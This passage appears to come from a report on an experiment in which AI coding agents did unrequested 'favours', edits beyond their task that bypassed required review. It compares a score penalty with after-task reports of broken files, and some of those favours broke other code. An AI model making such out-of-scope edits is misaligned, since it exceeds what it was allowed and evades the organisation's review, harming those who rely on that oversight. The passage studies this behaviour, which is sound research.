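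With the penalty, the share of completed favours that did harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the agents that needed the changes fell by the same amount. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of favours. It includes two conditions in which the agents had no penalty but received a report after each task on what their edits had broken.

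| Condition (200 tasks each) | Favours | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Report naming the files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Report naming the exact change | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but agents did 14 fewer favours overall. The number of harmless favours rose, which means many agents switched to safer edits instead of refusing to help. But the penalty also discouraged some safe help. In one task, an agent without the penalty made a harmless change to a single service's settings, while an agent with the penalty approved the same kind of change but did not edit the file.

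Reports on the exact change prevented almost as much harm as the penalty, and favours became more frequent. Unlike a score, the reports showed the agents which edit had caused the failure. All four conditions used one model, GPT-6-Luna, with 20 runs per condition, so other models may respond differently.

Actual tests determined the penalty, so these agents did not have to learn it from demonstrations. A learned penalty would contain false alarms and probably discourage more harmless help. Whether the 14 lost favours should count as a drawback also depends on the organisation, because even a harmless favour bypassed the review its rules required.
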